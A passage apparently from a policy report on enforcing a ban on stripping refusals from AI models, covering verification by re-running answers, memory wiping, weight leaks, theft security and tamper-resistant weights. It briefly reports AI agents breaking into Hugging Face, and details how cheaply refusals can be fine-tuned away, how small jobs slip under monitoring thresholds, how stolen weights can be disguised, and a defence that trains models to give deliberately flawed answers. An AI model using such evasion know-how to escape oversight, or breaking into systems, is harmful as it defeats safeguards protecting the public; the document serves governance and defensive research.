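These results don't cover the jobs that matter most for preserving refusals. Sarbakysh and Moskvin fine-tuned an existing model, but they updated all its weights and spread the work over two machines. They left adapters and reinforcement learning for future research. They also say bandwidth limits won't stop small training jobs inside a cluster and can't show which of two models a machine is running.

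The DiLoCo test suggests how much fine-tuning could happen between exchanges. Each machine trained for 500 steps between exchanges, whereas Qi's group fine-tuned Llama 2 on ten harmful examples in only five steps. Someone could also bring in an adapter trained elsewhere. At 1 megabyte per second, a 100-megabyte adapter would arrive in under two minutes.

One person can set up the software in a couple of weeks without new hardware. But this version runs on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify the readings. A separate device would be more secure. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, states could have secure limiters in place within a year.

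#### Clearing memory

To clear a machine, the operator fills all its memory with random data that can't be compressed. The inspector then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. If something else were hidden in memory, the machine wouldn't have room for all the random data and would have to fetch or recreate the missing pieces, which takes longer. Once the machine passes, the operator reloads the registered weights.

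Clearing a group of servers' working memory takes tens of minutes, and clearing their solid-state drives takes hours. Half an hour of wiping a day would take up about 2% of the time the machines could spend serving customers. Early experiments have begun, but *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates frequent wipes as possibly impractical within a year, because inspectors may not know about all the memory in a machine. It calculates that a hidden 1-gigabyte model would fill only 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 recent chips. A 100-megabyte adapter would fill a tenth as much.

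Even after a perfect wipe, someone could soon make another modified copy, since *Badllama 3* took only 45 minutes to remove the refusals from a model with 70 billion weights. Clearing memory would be more useful on occasions such as the day the ban takes effect, or after an approved experiment, when everyone knows that a modified copy exists.

| Tool | What it can detect | State of development | Cost | Small fine-tuning jobs |
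|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of permitted weights | A changed weights file | Mature | Almost nothing | Misses adapters in separate files |
| Network taps | Missing or rewritten records | Parts on sale, full system untested | Target below 10% of hardware cost | Supplies records only |
| Re-running a sample | Answers from an altered model | Worked in tests on Nvidia chips | Tens of processors for a few thousand answers a day | Detects the altered model in use |
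| Bandwidth limits | Training spread over many machines | Small prototype | A few person-weeks for the software | Misses jobs inside one machine |
| Clearing memory | Hidden copies and adapters | Early experiments | Minutes to hours of lost service | Removes copies until someone makes another |

### Checking answers instead of looking for training

Fine-tuning a model for 45 minutes on one chip in a fleet of 200,000 uses about 0.00002% of the fleet's capacity that day. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes checking that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation. That would greatly hinder a large secret training programme, but the remaining 5% is about 300,000 times as much as this fine-tuning job needs. The job would also be hard to detect with power meters, because it changes the power use of only one chip for less than an hour.

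Baker and colleagues study only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so they don't claim their methods would find a job this small. Extending the methods to find one would mean watching nearly everything anyone runs on a single chip.

An altered model is easier to detect when somebody uses it than when somebody trains it. The training happens once and may be over in minutes, but each answer from the model gives inspectors another chance to notice the change. They also don't need to know how the operator changed the model, because re-running can expose a full fine-tune, an adapter, a direct edit to the weights, steering, or a base model that never had safety training. This suits the register-based clause suggested earlier, which forbids running an unregistered version of a model but not making one.

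Inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether an answer was harmful. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. Checking which model produced an answer avoids most of that difficulty, because computers only have to compare the recorded result with the registered model's.

### How many answers to re-run

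Suppose that a fraction p of all answers come from an altered copy, and inspectors re-run n answers chosen at random. Each answer has a chance of 1 − p of coming from the registered model, so the chance that all n do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one altered answer is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of answers come from the altered copy and inspectors re-run 5,000 answers chosen at random, the chance that at least one of those came from the altered copy is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The total number of answers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a service with a billion answers a day needs a sample of about the same size as one with a million.

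| Share of answers from the altered copy | 1,000 re-run | 5,000 re-run | 50,000 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 63.2% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 39.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.3% |

If inspectors re-ran 5,000 answers every day, an operator who used the altered copy for 0.01% of answers would have a 39.3% chance of being caught on the first day and about a 97% chance within a week. By Cankaya's estimates, these checks would take at least 43 server processors, counting the extra work of imitating the original chips.

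The method is much weaker against someone who needs only a few answers, and a hundred could be enough for a weapons programme. Cankaya's draft uses the example of a fleet that handles 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of those went to an altered copy, a random sample of 5,000 would have about a 0.003% chance of including one.

Inspectors could improve their chances by sampling dangerous subjects more heavily. If software in the sealed room picked out 100,000 requests about pathogens, and all 100 altered answers were among them, altered answers would again make up 0.1% of the pool, and 5,000 re-runs would again have about a 99.3% chance of catching at least one. The provider's existing filters could sort some of the requests, but inspectors would have to check that the filters weren't leaving out relevant ones. Inspectors would also need rules to protect customers who ask legitimate questions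 about disease.

### What the calculation assumes

The 99.3% figure depends on complete records, so every answer has to pass through a tap, including answers to the developer's own staff and to government users. A register that covered only the public service would miss the place where a violation is most likely to be hidden.

Answers might also leak through hidden channels such as radio signals or the power supply. Cankaya thinks inspectors can realistically hold these channels below a few kilobits per second but can't eliminate them. That is slow enough to hamper the training of a large model. But at 1 kilobit per second, a 600-token answer, at two bytes per token, would still leak in about ten seconds.

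The calculation also assumes that re-running a model reproduces its answers exactly. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that current prototypes may leave about 1% of output traffic unexplained. If 1% of honest answers failed to match, a sample of 5,000 would produce about 50 false alarms and only five genuine ones, so inspectors could not clearly tell an altered model from noise. A more optimistic update to the article says that re-running looked feasible at short notice and that researchers would probably build prototypes within months.

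Even when inspectors can re-run a calculation exactly, a mismatch doesn't show what caused it, which could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The checks won't deter anyone if inspectors accept every excuse, but the agreement will soon collapse if they call every fault a violation. The two countries should agree in advance on what happens after a mismatch. They could first repeat the calculation, then open more of the surrounding records, and finally inspect the machine.

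Finally, the calculation assumes that no copy of the model runs on unmonitored hardware. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which is more than enough to do a small fine-tuning job and run the resulting model. A state could have copied the weights to such machines before the agreement began, and inspections of the declared data centres would not reveal this. Intelligence agencies might discover it through an informant or an intercepted message.

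### Checking the jobs a ban allows

If the ban exempts safety updates and research, inspectors will also have to check that the holder ran each job as approved. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that could help. It is designed for customers who want proof that a cloud company fine-tuned a model as agreed, but a regulator could use it in much the same way.

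AFTUNE starts from a published hash of the original model. During fine-tuning, the provider divides the work into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers and a few training steps, and records hashes of the numbers that pass between blocks. The customer later picks some blocks at random. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, repeats those blocks and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The customer never sees the weights. The enclave handles one block at a time, so it doesn't need enough memory for the whole model.

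A domestic regulator could use this to confirm that an update began from the registered weights and used the approved data and settings. Rival states would find it harder to rely on. Jin and colleagues did not study attacks on the enclave, and Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust each other's commercial chips to resist them. Rival governments might instead need to repeat the sampled blocks in a jointly guarded room. Exact matching would also be harder for training than for ordinary answers, because some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

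Neither method replaces the authority's own tests of whether the update made the model safer.

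## Enforcing the ban after weights leak

All the checks described so far depend on a holder of the weights who answers to an authority. Once a copy leaks, the authority has no service to close or log to inspect, and nobody can recall the copy. A provider can delete a dangerous fine-tuned model that it finds on its own servers, but the authority can't act against one on a stranger's hard drive until it learns that the model exists.

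When a developer publishes a model's weights, enforcers face the same problem as after a leak, starting on the day of release. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts such models with Anthropic's Claude, which some people used in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic runs Claude itself, so it could ban and report those accounts. The developer of an open-weight model might never hear of similar misuse. In a submission to the US Commerce Department, MIRI (2024) concluded that there is probably no way to regain control of widely available weights unless the developer built in some protection beforehand.

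If a thief hasn't yet passed on leaked weights, the authorities have an extra chance to enforce the ban because they may be able to recover the file. In the best-known leak, the file had already spread by the time anyone found out.

### What has leaked so far

Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge Today. A torrent lets users pass pieces of a file to one another without a central host. This one contained the versions with 7 billion and 65 billion weights, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks*. Meta later had GitHub remove a program for downloading the weights, but that did not stop the torrent.

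In January 2024, an anonymous 4chan user posted a link to weights from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. Users soon converted it into a format they could fine-tune and merged it with other models.

Someone with permission to use the weights leaked Mistral's model, and apparently Meta's too, so neither leak seems to have involved a break-in. The models were also fairly weak. The largest LLaMA took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, estimated at six operations per weight per token, which is below even the strictest proposed cap. It also had no safety training for fine-tuning to remove. A leak of a leading closed model would be far more serious.

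No leading developer appears to have confirmed a theft or leak of a closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. The closest case involved Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open-weight models for other businesses. Intruders breached its systems twice in October 2026, the second time through an outside cloud provider, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. Fireworks first told customers it had detected no access to their models. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that by 10 November the company had confirmed that the intruders reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. The weights probably belonged to customised versions of open models, and incomplete weights may be useless.

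Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 were reported as leaks, but the reports don't describe any copying of weights. In March, a default setting exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, some of which described the unreleased Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). In April, outsiders reportedly got access to Mythos by guessing where it was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic can close off that kind of access, but it could not cut off someone who had a stolen copy of the weights.

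The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because an intelligence service that had copied a model would keep quiet about it, and the developer might not have noticed.

### How well developers guard their weights

RAND set out five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each describes the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop:

1. amateurs
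2. professional attackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. the ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protections against attackers such as criminal groups. It expressly excluded the most sophisticated state attackers and insiders, so the protections are at roughly RAND's third level. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends about the second level for a model that could substantially help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and the third or fourth for one that could speed up or automate AI research. These recommendations don't show what level Google has reached. No leading developer appears to claim the fourth or fifth level for its weights.

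This is a poor fit for a treaty between rival powers, because the United States and China are the attackers described in the fourth and fifth levels. If either stole the other's model and fine-tuned it on hidden machines, inspections of the thief's declared data centres would not detect the fine-tuning.

A model is easier to guard when nobody is using it. A model that serves customers normally has to be held unencrypted in the memory of many machines, sometimes at several companies. MIRI argued in 2024 that weights are safer in fewer places, partly because each place can be better protected and partly because fewer people can share them. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype involved in the attack and restricted researchers' access to it, according to Fortune (2026).

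### Whether hardware is still a point of control

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues write that "it is not feasible to prevent people" from using models whose weights are already public, but they think states can still prevent "large modifications to them via post-training".

That claim relies on controlling chips. The draft requires states to register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for training a new model. But the limit for post-training is ten times lower, so the same unmonitored chips would reach it in about 73 days, and a violator could exceed it by running them longer. The draft can probably prevent very large modifications, but not those somewhat above its limit.

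Removing refusals takes so little computation that time is hardly a constraint. The main practical constraint is having enough chips to hold the model in memory.

#### The memory calculation

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up 500 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model fits on seven chips, which together hold 560 GB. Seven chips cost about $220,000 at the draft's price of about $500,000 for 16, or $14 an hour to rent at $2 per chip-hour.

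Training an adapter needs somewhat more memory than running the model. Suppose the adapter has a billion weights, a thousandth as many as the model. A common training method uses 16 bytes per trained weight, or 16 GB in total, to store the weight, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. Storing the model activations needed to compute the corrections might take another 10 or 20 GB for short examples with the usual memory-saving methods. The model's own weights can stay compressed because they don't change. The job barely fits on seven chips and fits comfortably on eight, the number in a standard server.

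The job would also be quick. Five passes over 100 examples of 500 tokens would take at most 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a model of this size. Eight H100s running at a tenth of their full speed would finish in about half an hour.

Full fine-tuning by the same method would need 16 bytes for each of the trillion weights, or 16,000 GB. Storing that much would take 200 chips before counting activations, far above the draft's 16-chip monitoring threshold. The threshold therefore makes it harder to retrain a whole model of this size, but it doesn't stop anyone from training an adapter that removes the model's refusals.

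#### Larger models and lower limits

Some models are now too big for this calculation. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has published Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 GB, and holding them in memory takes 18 H100s.

The original draft counted only computing power, but some chips have more memory for the same speed. Eleven of Nvidia's H200s, with 141 GB each, could hold Kimi K3 and would count as only 11 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a rule covering any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which would include the eleven H200s. The rule was a response to a different problem, secret training spread over many small clusters, and it nearly doubles the cost of such training.

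The new limit would be fairly easy to get round for this purpose. Storing Kimi K3's weights at 3 bits each would shrink the model to 1,050 GB, with some loss of quality. The owner could also keep part of the model in ordinary computer memory, which is slower but doesn't count towards the limit.

States could lower the limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues suggest it might have to fall to 8 H100s, but a single eight-chip server still wouldn't exceed that. They also expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Existing controls may be failing at much larger scales. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, claimed Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that were smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. If he is right, controls meant to restrict whole training clusters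 failed, and they would be very unlikely to catch one server.

Developers could instead tie a model to particular hardware. MIRI mentions research on models that run only on restricted chips, so a stolen copy would be useless without them. Like weights designed to resist fine-tuning, this protection would have to be in place before the leak, and it would not cover the open models people already have.

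### What states could still do

#### Takedowns

Most people download open models from a few sites, mainly Hugging Face. States could order these sites to remove leaked weights and versions of open over-cap models that no longer refuse harmful requests. A site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, but the hash won't match if the copy has been compressed or altered.

Takedowns would deter most businesses, as well as people who would use a modified model only if it were easy to download. They wouldn't stop anyone who can use a torrent or modify the model at home. A trillion-weight model is harder to share than LLaMA was because of its size, but this matters less once many people have the original. After that, people only have to share an adapter, and the one that removed Llama 3's refusals was smaller than 100 megabytes.

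Hosting sites can also help honest users avoid altered models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence that the July intruders had tampered with public models. If they had replaced a popular one, thousands of people might have downloaded a modified version without knowing. If the authority published the hashes of original open models, users could check their copies against them.

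But takedowns could hamper security teams. When Hugging Face investigated that break-in, the guardrails on closed models wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models, according to CBS News. That same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. A rule against modified versions would be much narrower than a ban on all open-weight models, but security teams could reasonably ask for an exemption.

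#### Duties on cloud companies

Governments could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent AI chips and to report suspicious jobs. Governments already regulate much larger rentals. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has applied to some data centres abroad that rent out advanced chips in bulk to firms based in China or in other places under US restrictions. Some existing operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

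That rule can hurt a company that trains large models. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the time between major releases from about six months to more than a year. But the rule applies to computing power equal to roughly 750 H100s, according to *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of Reuters' reporting. Training an adapter for a trillion-weight model takes about a hundredth of that.

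A treaty could apply similar duties to rentals of eight chips, but plenty of ordinary businesses rent that many. A cloud company that knows a customer's name still doesn't know what the customer is running. To find out, it would have to scan the rented machines for known models, and customers with trade secrets would object.

Even without scanning, identity checks would deter people who have to rent under their own names, and would leave a record for later investigations. They wouldn't affect people who own their chips, states with their own data centres, or customers of a cloud company outside the agreement.

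#### Criminal penalties

Penalties work best on people who have something to lose and whom the police can identify. The Mistral leak came from a customer's employee, who fits this description well and had little to gain. The threat of prison for leaking weights might have prevented the leak. Penalties would also influence companies. Transformer expects that putting Moonshot on a US trade blacklist would dissuade American companies from using its models.

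Thieves who want money are probably not the main danger. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that they couldn't profit by selling public access to a stolen model, because they would lack the developer's chips and economies of scale. He allows a possible exception for a strong model that the developer hasn't released. Criminals can more easily break into other people's paid accounts and resell access to the models. 林 cites research by Google and Mandiant estimating the resulting charges at up to $100,000 a day.

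That leaves thieves with political or military aims, whom penalties deter much less. A foreign intelligence officer is unlikely to face trial, and a terrorist already accepts greater risks. Penalties would also do little to deter hobbyists who fine-tune an open model at home. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence, and half an hour of fine-tuning on a private machine is very hard to detect.

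#### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is evidence that one model descends from another. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights have almost nothing in common, while a small amount of fine-tuning barely changes a model's weights. An investigator who has both files can therefore compare them weight by weight and usually tell at once whether one came from the other.

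A careful thief could disguise a stolen model's origin. For example, swapping two units within a layer, together with all their connections, reorders the weights without changing the model's answers, so a comparison of weights has to allow for tricks like this. Distillation hides the origin more thoroughly, because the new model gets its weights from its own training run.

If investigators can query a suspect model but not inspect its weights, they need a fingerprint that the developer planted in advance, such as a secret phrase that produces a particular answer. Further training may remove this fingerprint. Developers can also give each customer a slightly different copy, so that they can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it.

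Fingerprints would mostly deter companies from selling products based on a leaked model, since a competitor or former employee could expose them. They could also help hosting sites recognise altered copies and give prosecutors evidence. Possessing a published model is legal, but a prosecutor could compare its weights with the original to show that someone had changed them. Investigators need a suspect model to test, however, so fingerprints don't help them catch someone who fine-tunes a model and keeps it private.

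### How far preventing theft carries the ban

For closed models, the ban depends almost entirely on preventing theft of the weights. After a leak, the people states can still deter are mostly businesses, casual users and people with legitimate access. Groups that want help with a weapon are much harder to deter, and they are the main reason for protecting a model's refusals.

Theft prevention would also have to work for a long time. Suppose there are m closed models above the cap, and each has a chance q of leaking in any year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one in t years is

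P = 1 − (1 − q)^(mt).

If 20 models each have a 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is about 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is about 18%. These inputs are invented, and a single break-in could take several models. But MIRI's agreement might last for decades, so even good security leaves a considerable risk.

One leak wouldn't defeat the ban completely, because the other models would still be closed. The damage would depend on the information in the leaked model. States should therefore concentrate on the few models that contain the most dangerous information and require their holders to reach at least RAND's fourth security level.

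Preventing theft doesn't protect over-cap models whose weights are already open. It also matters less for closed models if an open model contains the same dangerous knowledge. Moonshot says Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some of them at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software from scratch. In 2024, MIRI estimated that open models were about two years behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persisted, keeping a model closed would keep its abilities out of open models for only about two years.

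If a compute cap prohibits training new models above it, open-weight developers will find it harder to catch up. Today's closed models could then keep their lead for much longer, at least until better training methods close the gap, and preventing theft would be worth more each year than it is now.

The ban should therefore include security rules as well as a rule against fine-tuning. Holders of the weights should have to report a suspected theft within days, while there may still be only one copy to recover. They should also limit the number of companies and sites that have the weights, and encrypt or destroy models over the cap that few people still use.

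## Weights made to resist fine-tuning

Once weights have leaked, the only technical protection left is whatever the developer built into them beforehand. Weights are tamper-resistant if removing their safeguards by further training is slow or expensive. Reliable tamper resistance would make a leak much less damaging, and a ban would depend less on catching people who break it. So far, no method gives a model lasting protection against someone who has the weights and is determined to change them. Some methods do make removal slower or more expensive. The best results come from models that never learned the dangerous material, but this approach does little for models that already have.

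### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by scrambling its activations on text related to biological weapons. During further training, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to recover the suppressed knowledge. The training program then measures how much the attacker recovered and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack recovers less.

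In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_safe(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ).

attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many attacks. L_safe is low when the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and L_keep is low when the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. For biology they were 4 and 1, and the developer's side of the training took 750 steps.

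The choice of L_safe mattered a great deal. An older approach maximized the attacker's prediction errors, but the model learned to produce huge errors for only the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. TAR instead rewards uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its probability over many possible next words. This hindered the simulated attacker throughout.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but are not dangerous themselves. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly with no safeguard and 28.1% with TAR. Across 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR version averaged 35.2% after the attack. Four other methods scored between 61.3% and 66.0%, so fine-tuning had undone most of their effect.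 TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

TAR did much less for refusals, which the ban is meant to preserve. After five attacks, a version trained to keep its refusals complied with 63.9% of harmful test prompts (61.7% in the paper's text), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

#### What happened when others repeated the attacks

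The average of 35.2% is also the wrong figure for judging security, because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran three of the original attacks five times each on a released TAR model, varying only the random numbers used in training. Two of these attacks had failed completely in the original tests, and the third had partly succeeded. In the new runs, the best of each attack's five attempts scored above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before safeguarding.

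According to Qi and colleagues, an earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps. The remaining resistance seemed to come from a disturbance in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

The side effects were worse than the first tests had shown. The TAR model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also helped with other kinds of harm more often, answering 18.8% of one standard set of harmful requests, up from 4.3%. A developer that added TAR to protect against biological misuse could therefore weaken the model's other refusals, just as a customer's fine-tuning can.

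Qi and colleagues recommend that developers say exactly which attacks a safeguard should withstand. They compare this with the ratings for burglary safes, where TL-15 means that a safe can resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A treaty authority could rate weights similarly, perhaps by how much money an attacker would have to spend.

### Tamper-resistance benchmarks in 2026

Defences used to be nearly impossible to compare because each came with its own attacks and its own measure of success. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each combination. Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. A trial counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.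 Without that condition, an attacker could get high harm scores from a ruined model, such as one that had dropped from 59% to 18% on the general test.

Every model's worst result was above 0.74. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had already added a defence, and these generally did no better under deliberate attack. The TAR defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Part of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

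Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no measurable effect on the other two. Two defences badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities and still left most of the harm in place.

The defences did better against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted its settings, a defence called Booster cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on the base version of Llama-3-8B the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. A customer who uploads a mostly harmless file to a hosted service is more like this weak attacker than someone who has stolen the weights is, so these defences may be more useful before the weights leak than afterwards.

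Larger models don't seem harder to tamper with, on the limited evidence so far. In a preliminary test with 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.81. Both of the larger models are probably above the strictest proposed compute cap.

Training for longer also helps the attacker. *TamperBench* cites a review which found that developers often reported resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences lasted only several hundred when outsiders tested them. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) takes six defences that work at first and continues the same attack for three full passes through the data, and the protection erodes. Developers have to settle the defence before release, without knowing how long an attacker will train.

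Random variation still makes some defences look better than they are. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares a new defence, BECON, with RepNoise, an older one that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. In one setting, RepNoise's harm scores in three runs were 9.63, 46.21 and 42.20, on a scale where lower is better. The first run alone would have made RepNoise look excellent. BECON scored between 32.90 and 34.33, far more consistent but no better on average in that setting.

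Even a model that fully resisted fine-tuning might not keep refusing harmful requests. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or activations instead, which takes much fewer resources than training. A leaked model would therefore need other protections too.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training

Safeguards added after pre-training are meant to suppress knowledge the model already has. A developer can instead remove the dangerous material from the pre-training data, so that an attacker has no suppressed knowledge to recover. Someone who fine-tunes such a model can make it willing to help with a weapon, but must also teach it the knowledge it would need to help.

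In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They compiled a list of terms found in papers on dangerous biology. Any document with at least two of the terms went to a classifier, a small model that decided whether to remove it. In the stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every such document, about 8% of the pre-training collection. Filtering with both the list and the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

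The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology that came without answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models still resisted this training substantially, for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added later. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly defeated the other safeguards they tried.

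That attack was over a thousand times as large as the 100-example job described earlier, but it would cost only around $100 in chip rental, since it took about 17 hours on two H200s. Its 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the model's pre-training data. A well-funded group could train on much more if it could find enough suitable text, and the experiment doesn't show how much fine-tuning would overcome the resistance.

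The models were also small and fairly weak. Each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train (by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token), roughly 2% of the strictest proposed cap. The tests covered factual knowledge, and a very capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

#### When the user supplies the missing material

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question.

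Circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's activations on harmful subjects, made the models much worse at using the summaries. Using it together with filtering gave the best protection overall, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with material in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. This is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where much of the difficulty is knowing what to look for and how the pieces fit together. A model ignorant of biology might be bad at that too, as people without training are. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says nobody seems to have tested this directly in large models, and that no existing safeguard both blocks such use of search tools and survives tampering.

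Filtering also does not preserve refusals. A model needs no rare knowledge to write a threatening letter or a scam email, so a filtered model that loses its refusals will do both. This limit may be acceptable for the few subjects where the knowledge itself is the main danger.

### Giving false answers after refusals are removed

In *Fool's Gold* (August 2026), Russinovich of Microsoft accepts that attackers will remove a model's refusals and tries to make the result useless to them. The released model still refuses harmful requests. If someone removes the refusals, it answers fluently and confidently but gets something essential wrong, such as a quantity or the order of the steps.

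To produce this behaviour, the developer simulates the removal of refusals during training and rewards false answers only in that state. Two other parts of the training keep the released model's refusals and ordinary answers unchanged. To check that the two states can be separated, Russinovich trained a model to produce a harmless marker phrase. The model produced the phrase in 0.55% of answers as released and in 99.98% after its refusals had been removed.

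He then applied the full method to eight models from five families and tested them on chemical and biological requests not seen in training. Seven passed the criteria he had set in advance. After their refusals were removed, those seven gave answers with a fatal flaw between 51% and 90% of the time, 27 to 84 percentage points more often than undefended models whose refusals had also been removed. A flaw counted as fatal if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. The eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave fatally flawed answers only 20% of the time.

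This is a lower standard than making the knowledge inaccessible. Russinovich argues that acting on a wrong answer wastes an attacker's time and materials, so a source loses its value if it is often wrong and nothing shows which answers are wrong.

#### How well the deception holds up

An attacker can ask the same question many times. In Russinovich's tests, 64 answers to each request were enough to assemble a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests to the defended Qwen3-14B and 62.5% of requests to Qwen3.5-27B. The tests used only 24 requests per model, but they show that a model can give many wrong answers and still reveal the right one to an attacker who keeps asking.

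Further fine-tuning also weakened the defence, by an amount that depended on the data. On Qwen3-14B, harmless data cut the rate of fatal flaws from 83.4% to 42.4%, but mostly by making the answers vaguer, and the share of correct details hardly changed. With 100 examples of harmful answers from another model, the rate fell to 29.5% and the share of correct details rose from 16.3% to 38.0%, still below the 52.6% of an undefended model. Anyone with a second source of information, as a state weapons programme would surely have, can therefore undo much of the protection.

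The defence doesn't protect against jailbreak prompts, because it takes effect only when someone changes the model. It is also useless if a copy of the model without the defence is public, because an attacker would use that copy instead.

#### Objections to deliberate deception

The defended models' false instructions can hurt people. In an audit, 6.9% of their answers potentially increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich acknowledges that nobody has yet found a way to make the false answers reliably safe.

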